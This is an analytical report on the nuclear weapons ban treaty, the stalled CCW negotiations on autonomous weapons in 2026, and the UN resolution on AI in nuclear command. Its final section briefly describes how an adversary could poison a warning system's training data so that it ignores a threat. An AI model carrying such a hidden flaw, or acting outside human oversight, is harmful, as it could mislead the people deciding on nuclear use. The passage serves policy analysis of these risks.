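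The political scientists Jonathon Baron, Rebecca Davis Gibbons and Stephen Herzog surveyed 1,333 people in Japan for *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2020). About 75 per cent supported the treaty, 17.7 per cent opposed it and 7.3 per cent were undecided. Some respondents read the government's policy arguments against joining, and others were given information about what other people thought, as a form of social pressure. Neither treatment turned the majority against the treaty, and a majority of every demographic group supported it.

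*Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (2022) reports a related experiment by the same three researchers in the United States. Around 65 per cent of Americans supported the treaty to begin with, and critical messages reduced that support. The difference from Japan is unsurprising, because Japanese respondents grow up with Hiroshima and Nagasaki as part of their national history. They have probably heard both sides before, so they learn less from a paragraph in a survey.

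These results matter less than they seem to, for two reasons. First, they measure what people think of the treaty, while the theory is about how the treaty changes people's view of the weapons. A direct test would tell a random half of the respondents that most countries have banned nuclear weapons, then ask all respondents whether their own country should rely on nuclear weapons. Second, public support has not changed government policy. Japan has never sent an official observer to a meeting of the parties, despite strong domestic pressure to attend the one in March 2025. Nihon Hidankyo, the organisation of Japanese atomic bomb survivors, had received the Nobel Peace Prize a few months earlier.

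Opinion also changes when people feel threatened. In June 2022, four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the German television programme *Panorama* published a poll in which 52 per cent wanted the American nuclear weapons in Germany kept or increased, and 39 per cent wanted them withdrawn. Earlier polls had usually found a majority for withdrawal. A German can, without contradiction, support a worldwide ban and want American bombs in Germany until there is one, which is roughly the German government's position.

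### The policies of nuclear-armed and umbrella states

NATO declared in September 2017 that the treaty would be ineffective, would divide states and might harm the NPT. In December 2020, just before the treaty entered into force, NATO also rejected any argument that it contributed to customary law, as the five nuclear-weapon states had done in a joint statement in 2018. Such objections help a government to escape any customary rule that may develop. They suggest that the governments' lawyers took the treaty's long-term effects seriously, although lawyers routinely object to much less important texts as a precaution.

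In the treaty's first years, several umbrella states moved a little closer to it. The Arms Control Association's *States-Parties Meet on Nuclear Arms Ban Treaty* reports that Germany, the Netherlands and Norway observed the Vienna meeting in 2022, as did Finland and Sweden, which had not yet joined NATO. The German delegate said that joining the treaty "would collide with our membership in NATO including nuclear deterrence", but offered dialogue and practical cooperation. Campaigners saw even this as progress, because in 2016 the United States had urged its allies to stay away from the negotiations.

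The progress did not last, and none of the 31 umbrella states that oppose the treaty came to the meeting of March 2025. Norwegian People's Aid links their absence to the tense security situation in Europe. Australia is the main exception. Its Labor Party promised in 2018 to sign the treaty when in government. After Labor won the 2022 election, Australia began abstaining on the annual UN resolution instead of voting against it, but it has not signed the treaty. No nuclear-armed state or American ally voted more favourably in December 2025 than Australia, which abstained. Kawasaki reported that the deputy speaker of Australia's lower house would observe the review conference.

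Governments can also face strong pressure to stay out of the treaty, and in Sweden the fear of losing American help outweighed ministers' discomfort about nuclear weapons. After Sweden voted for the treaty in 2017, the American defence secretary, James Mattis, reportedly warned in a letter that signing it could damage military cooperation between the two countries. The Swedish government ordered an inquiry and announced in 2019 that it would not sign for the time being. Sweden applied to join NATO in 2022 and became a member in 2024, which made it an umbrella state.

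Other allies are discussing a larger role for nuclear weapons. In March 2025, Poland's president repeated a request for the United States to station nuclear weapons in Poland. Japan has followed three principles since the 1960s: not to possess nuclear weapons, not to make them and not to let them in. Kawasaki describes a debate there about relaxing the third principle, as the United States develops a nuclear cruise missile that it might deploy in East Asia. Norwegian People's Aid also found more talk in Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea of acquiring their own nuclear weapons.

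The best evidence that the treaty has influenced policy concerns threats to use nuclear weapons. In June 2022 its members, meeting in Vienna, condemned "any and all nuclear threats", whether explicit or implicit, while Russia was making such threats over Ukraine. That November the leaders of the G20, which includes six nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, China, India, Britain and France), declared the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". Campaigners claim some credit, and they may deserve it, because Indonesia, which chaired the G20 that year, had already signed the treaty, and officials often borrow language from existing texts. But China and India had their own reasons to oppose a nuclear war in Europe, and governments had treated the use of nuclear weapons as nearly unthinkable long before 2017. The G20 leaders also did not criticise any country for having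 nuclear weapons, and the treaty was meant to add a norm against possession.

### Arsenals and spending

The number of warheads available for use fell to a recent low of 9,272 in 2017, the year the treaty was adopted. It has risen every year since, by 473 in total. China accounts for most of the increase, having more than doubled its arsenal from roughly 270 warheads. Of the world's usable warheads, 4,012 were deployed on missiles or at bomber bases in early 2026, up 108 from a year earlier. Hans Kristensen, who leads the counting at the Federation of American Scientists, told reporters in March that "the era of nuclear reduction is over" (Euronews, 2026).

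The world's total number of nuclear warheads, including retired ones, fell by only 144 in 2025. Norwegian People's Aid expects that it could soon rise for the first time since 1986, because Russia and the United States are dismantling fewer old warheads each year while new ones enter service. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute judged that the two countries' usable stockpiles have been fairly stable but that their modernisation programmes will probably enlarge them (quoted in The Washington Times, 2026).

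ICAN estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states spent $100 billion on their nuclear weapons in 2024, almost $10 billion more than in 2023. The United States is upgrading or replacing every warhead and delivery system it has, which could cost up to $2 trillion. Russia tested a nuclear-powered cruise missile, the Burevestnik, in October 2025 and claimed that it flew 14,000 kilometres. But Russia's new heavy missile, the Sarmat, is more than eight years late and has failed most of its test launches. Norwegian People's Aid attributes Russia's delays to inefficiency, poor quality control, sanctions and the cost of the war in Ukraine, and does not mention stigma.

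Five countries host another state's nuclear weapons, and two more, Belarus and Britain, began preparing to after 2017. Russia announced in 2023 that it had placed weapons in Belarus, and Britain has been upgrading an air base at Lakenheath for American bombs. Outsiders have not confirmed that warheads have arrived at either place.

Nuclear-armed governments still publicize their weapons, though one would expect them to say less if stigma were growing. China drove nuclear missiles through Beijing in a parade in September 2025, and Russia had done the same in Moscow that May. In a televised speech in March 2026, President Emmanuel Macron promised to increase the number of French warheads for the first time in decades. Countries that make cluster munitions tend to be quieter about it. Some nuclear-armed governments do disclose less than they used to. In 2021 Britain stopped publishing the number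 of warheads it deploys, and Macron announced in the same speech that France would no longer give exact figures for its arsenal. But the wish to hide this information from an enemy is enough to explain both decisions.

### The critics and the advocates' replies

#### No nuclear-armed state has disarmed

Watterson argues that the treaty has failed to persuade the only states that could carry it out, and that its supporters have not seriously tried. He writes that they call deterrence a scam without explaining why the nuclear-armed powers have avoided major direct wars with each other. He says they also haven't shown that precision weapons could replace nuclear ones, or that inspectors could catch a state that kept a few warheads while its rivals destroyed theirs. He also objects that the treaty treats all arsenals alike, although some may be much more dangerous than others.

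Advocates reply, first, that the treaty needs time. France and China joined the NPT only in 1992, 24 years after it opened for signature, and had criticised it for much of that time. The precedent is weaker than it looks, because the NPT let both countries keep their nuclear weapons, while the ban treaty would require them to give them up.

Their more substantial reply is that waiting is risky. Mabhongo told the review conference that the idea of keeping nuclear weapons forever and never using them "defies credibility" (allAfrica, *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'*, 2026). The arithmetic supports him if the yearly risk is constant and not tiny. If the risk is one per cent a year, the chance of at least one nuclear use within fifty years is about 40 per cent, but if it is 0.01 per cent a year, the chance is only about 0.5 per cent. Mian and Kütt, who advise the treaty's members on science,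 say that the available data cannot support a meaningful estimate of the risk. The absence of nuclear war for some eighty years could be due to effective deterrence or to a good deal of luck.

Watterson accepts that accidents are a real danger but asks whether technology, such as AI-powered command systems, could make it manageable. He adds that such systems might create new weaknesses. A nuclear-armed government could still use the promise of better software to answer the treaty's argument about accidents, and so treat AI in nuclear command as a reason to keep its weapons.

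#### The pressure falls mainly on democracies

A campaign to stigmatise nuclear weapons needs newspapers that will print its claims, members of parliament who will ask questions and pension funds that answer to their members. Norway and the Netherlands have all of these, but Russia and North Korea do not. If stigma worked only in democracies, it could lead NATO countries to weaken their defences while their adversaries kept theirs, making the West less safe.

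Advocates point out that the treaty's rules are the same for everyone and that Russia and China also want to be well regarded by African, Asian and Latin American governments, most of which support the treaty. Several of Russia's partners, including Cuba, Venezuela, Nicaragua and Kazakhstan, are members and so may not host Russian nuclear weapons. This adds little, however, because all four already belonged to nuclear-weapon-free zones. The mild response to the Russian missile test in Kazakhstan also suggests that members are reluctant to put pressure on a Russian partner.

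So far the feared imbalance has not appeared, because the campaign has not weakened Western nuclear forces. The treaty has avoided this harm only because it has had little effect in the countries where it should have had the most.

#### The treaty harms the NPT

When NATO condemned the treaty in 2017, one of its concerns was that a rival agreement would divide NPT members and draw attention away from the NPT. Critics also feared that states might use the new treaty, with its weaker inspection rules, as an excuse to leave the NPT.

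No state has done so. Norwegian People's Aid counts 73 states that belong to all five global treaties on weapons of mass destruction. The nuclear ban treaty is one of the five and had 74 parties, so nearly every member has also joined the other four. The NPT's review conference failed in 2015, before the ban negotiations had begun. It failed again in 2022 because Russia objected to passages about a Ukrainian nuclear power station that its forces had occupied. IPS reports that the draft outcome of the 2026 conference mentioned the ban treaty only briefly, so the treaty was hardly the main subject there.

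Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, argues in *NPT Preparatory Committee concludes without adopting recommendations* (2025) that the NPT is in trouble because its five nuclear-weapon states refuse to disarm as they promised, not because of the ban treaty. This explanation is too simple for 2022, but the ban's advocates have the stronger argument overall. None of the countries now debating whether to build their own nuclear weapons has joined the ban, and building them would damage the NPT far more than a second treaty would.

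### Why cause is hard to establish

The treaty entered into force in January 2021, and Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine 13 months later. Since then, Europeans have also come to doubt American protection, and China has built up its forces. Norwegian People's Aid itself names these three developments as the main reasons governments attach more value to nuclear weapons. They are large enough to hide a modest effect of the treaty, if there is one. Without the treaty, Germany might have gone further, or Australia might still be voting no, but there is no way to test this.

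The growth of arsenals therefore does not refute the theory of stigma, and for the same reason a bank's decision to divest does not confirm it. Comparing members with non-members does not help much either, because members relied less on nuclear weapons than non-members did even before joining.

It would be more informative to compare investment in companies that make nuclear weapons with investment in similar arms companies that do not. If stigma affects finance, investors should leave the nuclear weapons makers faster, and the gap should have widened after 2017. Researchers could check this with the records that PAX and ICAN already use. Government archives may also show whether the treaty hindered nuclear planning in NATO, as American officials predicted in 2016. They should record any case in which ministers turned down an exercise, a port visit or a weapon because of the treaty.

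The strongest evidence for the theory would be a sacrifice by a government that the treaty does not bind. An umbrella state might send its ally's weapons home, or refuse to take part in nuclear exercises, and cite the treaty as a reason while the military threat stayed the same. Evidence against the theory would be a government that took on a larger nuclear role without losing votes, investment or friends. Britain, France, Belarus and Sweden have all taken on such a role since 2017, with no obvious damage to their relations with their allies.

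The treaty would also be tested if a member felt seriously threatened. The stigma against landmines did not stop five countries, all of which border Russia, from withdrawing from the treaty that bans them. No party has left the nuclear ban treaty, but none of its five European members borders Russia, and most of the others have no nuclear-armed enemy, so staying in has required little sacrifice.

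Supporters also need to say how long they are prepared to wait, since a prediction without a date can never be proven wrong. Watterson predicts the opposite and gives a date. He expects the treaty to be in no better position at its next review conference, due six years after the first. He will be wrong if even one host country has returned its ally's nuclear weapons by then because of the treaty.

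## The campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons

Several organisations that had campaigned against landmines and cluster munitions took up autonomous weapons before the nuclear ban treaty existed. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on weapons that could choose and attack targets without human intervention. In April 2013 Human Rights Watch, Article 36, Mines Action Canada and others launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now called Stop Killer Robots, in London. They knew the methods of humanitarian disarmament well because several of them had helped devise them. But they had no victims to bring to Geneva, because no army was known to have used a fully autonomous weapon against people.

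### A decade of expert talks

Governments responded quickly at first. In November 2013 the members of the CCW agreed to discuss the subject, and experts met informally in each of the next three years. A formal group of governmental experts took over in 2017. Two years later the members endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles, including that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them.

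After that, the consensus rule held the talks back. An early sign came in November 2018, when the annual meeting of CCW members extended the talks but gave them less time and no clear objective, as the Future of Life Institute (2018), a think tank that campaigns for a treaty, complained. *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* (Klare, 2022) reported that the CCW's sixth review conference ended in December 2021 without binding controls, after eight years of discussion. Amnesty International UK blamed Russia and the United States, and said that campaigners now thought they might need a separate process.

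Instead, governments gave the CCW another chance. In 2023 its members told the expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording let states that wanted a treaty and states that wanted voluntary guidelines work on the same document. The Dutch chair produced a draft, the "rolling text", and revised it from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil announced on behalf of 42 countries that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 countries held that view, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). That count comes from Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of the advocacy group Stop Killer Robots.

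### Ban some weapons, regulate the rest

The campaign began by asking for a complete ban, as the campaign against landmines had. But many navies already had guns that detect and shoot down incoming missiles with little or no human action, because a missile may leave the crew only seconds to respond. Few governments would give up these guns, which most campaigners did not see as the problem.

Most supporters of a treaty therefore came to favour two sets of rules, one that bans some autonomous weapons and another that limits the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed an influential version in May 2021. Its proposal would ban autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to attack people. For all others, it would limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. It would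 also keep them away from civilians and require a person to supervise them and be able to intervene.

Under these rules, a ship's gun that fires only at missiles over open sea would remain legal. A small drone that searches for tanks could be legal if it flew briefly over a stretch of front without civilians, but it would be illegal if its operator set it to search for soldiers. The ban on searching for soldiers is the most demanding of these rules, since infantry are a major target of drones in Ukraine.

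Many governments prefer a narrower ban on only those weapons that nobody could use without breaking the law of war. Such weapons are already unlawful, so the treaty's main effect would come from its limits on other weapons. Those limits depend on what human control means. Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and the Red Cross and most supporters of a treaty use it. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which leaves a commander more room to decide that little judgment is appropriate.

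### The votes in the General Assembly

Austria and its partners first brought the subject to a vote in the First Committee in 2023. The committee has adopted a resolution on it every year since.

| First Committee vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

The vote totals have barely changed, but the resolutions have become more ambitious. The 2023 resolution asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. In October 2026 the committee urged CCW members to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", as Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Løvold writes a newsletter about the talks and clearly favours a treaty. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against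 the 2026 resolution. The United States had voted in favour in 2023 and 2024 but changed sides in 2025, under the Trump administration.

The 163 votes do not measure support for a treaty, because an "instrument" can be a voluntary code and a government that wants only a code could vote for the text. The highest count of countries that support a treaty is 130, which Løvold takes from Automated Decision Research in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). During the review conference in November, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it. Even this count, the lowest, would be about three quarters of the CCW's 128 members if all 98 states belonged to it.

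### The objectors' reasons

Russia contends that the law of war already governs autonomous weapons, according to Jurist, a legal news service. That law forbids attacks on civilians, and attacks expected to harm civilians excessively compared with the military gain. It applies to every weapon, including those invented after it was written. On this view, a commander who releases a drone without knowing what it will hit is already breaking the law, and a new treaty would only repeat the prohibition.

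Most governments at the November conference answered that the states that negotiated the existing law did not have automated targeting in mind. Their case is strongest for weapons that stay in the air for hours. A commander may judge at noon that an area is free of civilians, and the drone may attack at three, after a bus has arrived. Existing law requires precautions but sets no numerical limit on how long or how far a commander may rely on the earlier judgment, so two armies can apply it in good faith and reach different answers. The history of landmines also weakens the Russian argument. The law already prohibited indiscriminate attacks in the 1990s, and governments still found that a specific ban changed what their armies bought and kept.

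The other main reason is military. In a 2018 paper for the CCW, the United States argued that autonomous functions could reduce civilian harm, for example by helping weapons hit their targets more accurately or destroy themselves when they miss. Armies have found another use for autonomy in Ukraine, where both sides jam the radio link between drones and their pilots. A drone that can finish an attack alone still works when the link fails. Russia argued in a 2024 paper, which it cited again in November, that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against the defence interests of states. In May 2023, a Russian diplomat had told a UN debate more bluntly that many delegations gave priority to human control but that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different", according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

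The American claim about accuracy may be true of some weapons, but it does not justify opposing all binding rules. A treaty could permit the weapons that reduce harm and prohibit the others, which is roughly what the Red Cross proposes. The military argument is harder to answer, because a ban on autonomous weapons that attack people would take away something that armies at war want.

Opposition to a treaty goes beyond the five states that voted no. South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany resisted a binding agreement in November and advocated a voluntary one, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). The same report describes European and NATO states as supportive of a new protocol or willing to accept one. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a government may prefer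 a voluntary agreement and still not block a treaty.

### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW expert group agreed on its set of elements in September 2026, after the United States and Russia deleted or weakened many widely supported passages. One person familiar with the talks described the process to the Washington Post as "death by a thousand paper cuts". The group's work was to be the starting point for the seventh review conference of the CCW, which was due to meet in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026.

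Supporters still expected that they could ask for a treaty. Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes a New York forum in late September, sponsored by six governments, the Red Cross and other organisations, where ministers and UN officials called for negotiations. In October Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the expert group negotiate a protocol in 25 days of meetings and deliver a draft in 2027. On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable of fifteen days of negotiation in each of 2027 and 2028. Stop Killer Robots wanted a one-year deadline and said that a mandate with no specified outcome would be "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject".

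#### The dispute over observers

Before anyone could discuss these proposals, Russia objected to the agenda. The European Union attends CCW meetings as an observer and has often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. In the week before the conference, Russia refused to approve the agendas of two smaller CCW meetings, on mines and on explosive remnants of war, unless observers spoke only in a single slot at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner". It also wanted to let any member stop the whole slot by complaining. Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers say, and even the United States objected. Both meetings ended without an agenda, as Løvold reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026).

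Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) describes how Russia disrupted the opening of the review conference on Monday by raising the same dispute. The Guardian's sources inside the talks accused Russia of filibustering. Russia had a real grievance about the EU's statements, but the dispute also used up time at a five-day conference. On the final day, a delegation from Egypt, which is outside the CCW, shouted at the chair because the negotiations had excluded non-members.

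#### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Early in the week, a clear majority backed the plan for a protocol by 2028, and a dozen states supported the one-year deadline. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the text then changed.

| When | What the draft mandate proposed |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 |
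| Thursday evening | The same, but with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A protocol; then an instrument with "the presumption of a protocol"; then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
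| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate" an instrument by consensus, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. The majority made repeated concessions to win Russian and American consent, and by two in the morning it had given up the promise of a treaty. Russia still refused to accept the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". The conference adopted the final text shortly before five.

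The change of noun in the Geneva mandate matters more than the change of verb, which diplomats and campaigners concentrated on. The verb "elaborate" does not rule out a binding treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly, at Russia's own initiative, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted that convention five years later. The Geneva mandate is weak because it calls for an "instrument" without specifying its legal status or content. The expert group will work on the text in 2027 and 2028 before the members decide whether it becomes a binding protocol, and any member can block that decision too.

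Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the talks, called the mandate a "significant step forward" in a press release quoted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Thöni told AFP that he expects the work to clarify which weapons the law of war forbids and which it allows governments to regulate (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026). There has been some progress since 2023, when the group could write only elements of an instrument. But after three years of work, and with a majority of around three quarters, the supporters were no closer to a decision that the result would be legally binding. The Red Cross said it "regrets" the failure to agree on a clear mandate for a treaty.

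Accounts differ on how responsible the United States was for this. Løvold blames both Russia and the United States. Diplomats cited by the Guardian said Russia stalled while American delegates looked for a compromise, but the paper also reported that the United States had proposed taking five years to work out a mandate. Russia probably determined the final wording, since the last objections were Russian. However, the United States had already opposed a binding mandate, and because Russia refused, it never had to decide whether to block one alone.

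### The ban on blinding lasers

Campaigners against autonomous weapons often cite the CCW's success in banning blinding lasers before armies used them widely. In the 1980s several armies were developing lasers to damage an enemy's eyes or optical equipment. Sweden and Switzerland first proposed a ban in 1986. The Red Cross then held a series of meetings where eye doctors, psychiatrists, laser specialists and lawyers described what the weapon would do to a person. Their main finding was that it would destroy the retina at once and that no treatment could restore the victim's sight.

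In 1995 Human Rights Watch published details of American laser programmes, while a Chinese company offered a portable blinding laser for sale. The United States had resisted a ban, but that September it announced a policy against lasers designed to blind people permanently. A month later the CCW's first review conference adopted the ban by consensus as a new protocol, though it failed to agree on landmines.

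The protocol is narrow. It prohibits the use and transfer of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness in people without optical aids, but it does not forbid states from making or keeping them. Lasers that measure distance or guide bombs remain legal, even if they sometimes blind someone by accident. Armies therefore gave up little, because they kept the lasers they valued and could use bullets or shells in place of the banned ones.

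Nobody has confirmed the use of such weapons on any scale since. The ban therefore seems to have worked, though armies may also have decided the weapons were not worth the trouble. The CCW has banned no other weapon since 1995. Its most recent protocol, from 2003, deals with clearing explosives after a war.

The ban on blinding lasers shows that governments can prohibit a weapon before it has thousands of victims. The CCW could agree so easily because the major powers did not much want these lasers and negotiators could describe the banned weapon by its purpose. A test of purpose would not separate legal drones from illegal ones, because a maker may design a single drone to let either the pilot or the software choose the target, depending on the setting.

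### Why the older arguments fit badly

*How (Not) to Stop the Killer Robots* (2021), by the German political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, compares Stop Killer Robots with the campaigns against blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions. Rosert and Sauer looked at how each campaign described the weapon, which people and governments it involved, and where it sought a treaty. They concluded that Stop Killer Robots was unlikely to succeed in the CCW because it had copied earlier campaigns too closely. Sauer himself supports regulation and belongs to a group of experts that helped to found Stop Killer Robots.

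Unlike earlier campaigns, this one could not easily show what the weapon did to people, which is part of the difficulty. Landmines and cluster munitions had left many survivors, and eye doctors could describe a laser injury precisely. Autonomous weapons had few identified victims, and they cause no distinctive injury. Someone hit by an autonomous drone has the same wounds as someone hit by a piloted one.

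Rosert and Sauer also point out that autonomy is a function and not an object. A deminer can hold up a mine, but many different weapons could select and attack targets on their own, sometimes after only a software change. The campaign's images of humanoid robots made the subject memorable but also made it look like science fiction. Because autonomy is useful to armies, governments had much stronger reasons to keep it than to keep blinding lasers.

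The campaign's legal argument was also fragile. Campaigners said that machines could not reliably distinguish civilians from soldiers, much as campaigners had said of mines. Better software could make that objection obsolete, and a government could answer that any weapon unable to tell the difference is already illegal. Rosert and Sauer recommended arguing instead that letting a machine decide to kill a person violates human dignity, however accurate the machine is. They also advised campaigners to look for another forum and to ask for a duty of human control, which covers a function better than a ban on a type of weapon does.

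Events since 2021 have supported much of this analysis. Two review conferences have failed, which supports the warning about the CCW. The legal argument also favoured the objectors, as the drafts of November 2026 show. By Thursday the draft included a sentence suggesting that the protocol would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and would develop new rules only "where necessary", which came close to accepting the Russian position. Most supporters now ask for human control, and Stop Killer Robots had begun to do so before the article appeared.

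Campaigners can now point to reported victims, but they still have difficulty proving that software chose the targets. In August 2026 the New York Times reported on civilian deaths that it linked to autonomous weapons in Ukraine, and in November Brazil's delegate told the conference that these "are not weapons of the future". The wreckage may look the same whether a person or software chose the target, and the army that launched the drone keeps the records. A campaign could still use such cases as the cluster munition campaign used southern Lebanon, where the victims persuaded Norway and dozens of other governments, but not Israel, to support a ban.

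Military usefulness is a less consistent obstacle than the comparison implies. Ukraine uses increasingly autonomous drones and needs them more than almost any other country does, yet the Guardian listed it among the states that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one. Ukraine may have expected Russia to block the protocol anyway, in which case supporting it would not have restricted Ukraine's own drones. It may also want limits on weapons that Russia uses against its cities.

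The article leaves out one possible benefit of spending years in the wrong forum, which is that moderate governments may need to see the CCW fail before they will leave it. The failed NPT conference of 2015 pushed many of them towards a nuclear ban in the same way. Even so, supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have been unusually patient, staying in the CCW after its failure in 2021 and losing another five years. Canada turned away from the CCW within months of its failure on mines, and Norway did so within months of its failure on cluster munitions.

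### Negotiating outside the CCW

Supporters could ask the General Assembly to convene a negotiation, as it did by majority vote for the nuclear ban. All UN members could then take part, including Egypt and other states outside the CCW. The First Committee normally votes in October or November, so the ordinary timetable would produce a mandate in late 2027. Or one government could invite willing states to its capital, as Canada and Norway did. This would probably be quicker, but it needs a host prepared to pay for the meetings and displease its allies. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties against cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, told the Guardian that governments can negotiate such a treaty in 15 months.

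Campaigners now want to move the negotiations to another forum. In Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, urges frustrated governments to go to "an assembly where their voices will be heard". Before the conference opened, Grete Herlofson, head of the Norwegian Red Cross, asked Norway and others to prepare a "parallel process" modelled on the mine and cluster munition treaties. Stop Killer Robots did not get the mandate it asked for, and by its own standard states should have rejected the one they adopted.

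Governments have been more careful. Austria is closest to the campaigners' position. It leads the annual resolution and in 2024 held a large conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna, as it had on nuclear weapons before the nuclear ban. But it joined the other six governments in asking the CCW for a protocol first. Belgium warned in October that failure to adopt a treaty mandate would "significantly weaken" confidence in the CCW, but did not promise to leave. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren’t Waiting* finds that governments in Latin America and Africa have used regional meetings to call for regulation, which means a separate process could find support outside Europe.

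The United States, India, France and Germany have long defended the CCW because it includes the main military powers. A separate treaty would probably not include the United States, Russia and Israel, and perhaps not China, Turkey and South Korea, all of which develop such weapons. Its members could then be fighting with slower or more easily jammed weapons than those of an enemy that had not joined. A similar fear recently led governments near Russia to leave the landmine treaty. Before the conference, the Swiss journalist Burkhalter cited those withdrawals as one reason an agreement to negotiate would have been a strong signal.

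This objection is more serious for a treaty on autonomous weapons than for the nuclear ban treaty, because members would have to give up more. Few of the states that joined the nuclear ban could have built a nuclear weapon, whereas nearly all of them could buy or assemble an autonomous drone. The treaty would therefore restrain armies that might otherwise use the weapons, but fewer governments might join for the same reason.

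A treaty without the main producers could still affect them through trade. Turkey, Israel and South Korea export weapons to many countries, and a government that joined could no longer buy drones designed to find and attack people autonomously. If enough customers joined, manufacturers would have a reason to sell versions that require a pilot's approval for each attack. The effect would be fragile, since a buyer that changed its mind might need only a software update to remove that requirement.

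The new mandate makes leaving harder for now. A reluctant government can say that the expert group should be allowed to finish in 2028 and that a rival negotiation would be a distraction. No government appears to have announced separate talks in the two weeks after the conference. If Austria or another state asks the First Committee to convene them in 2027, support will probably fall below 163 votes, just as support for nuclear disarmament talks fell once their aim became a ban. But the sponsors could lose forty votes and still have enough to begin.

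## The United Nations resolution on AI in nuclear command

A treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover the software in a nuclear warning centre, because that software does not attack anything. The UN General Assembly addressed nuclear command separately in resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, which it adopted on 1 December 2025. This was its first attempt to deal with AI in nuclear command.

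Mexico led the work and began consultations in July 2025. It told the First Committee that the resolution would cost nothing and create no new body or process, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic record of the debate. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta joined Mexico as main sponsors of the draft, which the United Nations published under the same title that October. Ten more countries, including Brazil, Chile, Indonesia and Ireland, added their names. All six main sponsors belong to the nuclear ban treaty, and the other ten have at least signed it. Kazakhstan supported the draft although it lets Russia test missiles on its territory and Russia urged every delegation to vote against the text.

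### How AI could lead to nuclear use

The resolution's preamble describes how AI could make nuclear use more likely. When AI takes over some of the work of assessing a situation and advising on it, people control less of the process. The information they receive may be distorted, and they have less time to act on it. The Assembly considers this most dangerous at stages such as the decision to launch.

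The Assembly's second argument is that the software itself may go wrong. It may malfunction, an intruder may manipulate it, or biases in its training data and design may lead it to produce "hallucinations", plausible but false outputs. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) explain in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that an enemy could tamper with the training data to teach a warning system to ignore a particular threat, and the system's owner might not notice until a crisis. In both arguments, the danger is the "accidental, unintended or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons".

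The second argument is stronger, because all current AI systems make errors. The first depends on how a government uses the technology, which might save time as well as take it away. The Assembly mentions only the possible loss of time.

Braulio Fausto, a Mexican diplomat, gave a more balanced account at an ICAN forum in New York on 29 November 2026. According to *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026), he accepted that AI could improve situational awareness and identify threats more accurately, but warned that its speed could leave less time to deliberate and calm a crisis. He added that governments would have to work out what complex software was doing as well as what their rivals intended. For example, a leader who receives a surprising warning might have to judge whether the enemy has changed its plans or the model has made a mistake.

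### What the Assembly asked for

The Assembly "demands" that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology", until all nuclear weapons are gone. "Demands" is a strong verb for a body that can only recommend. But a state could use AI in every part of nuclear command and still comply, as long as people controlled and oversaw the systems.

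The demand is broader in one respect than the promise the American and Chinese presidents made in 2024, which the resolution cites. That promise concerns only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the Assembly's demand covers the systems that inform the decision and carry it out. The word "including" also extends the demand to older automation that follows fixed rules, so a government could not escape it by arguing that its software is not AI.

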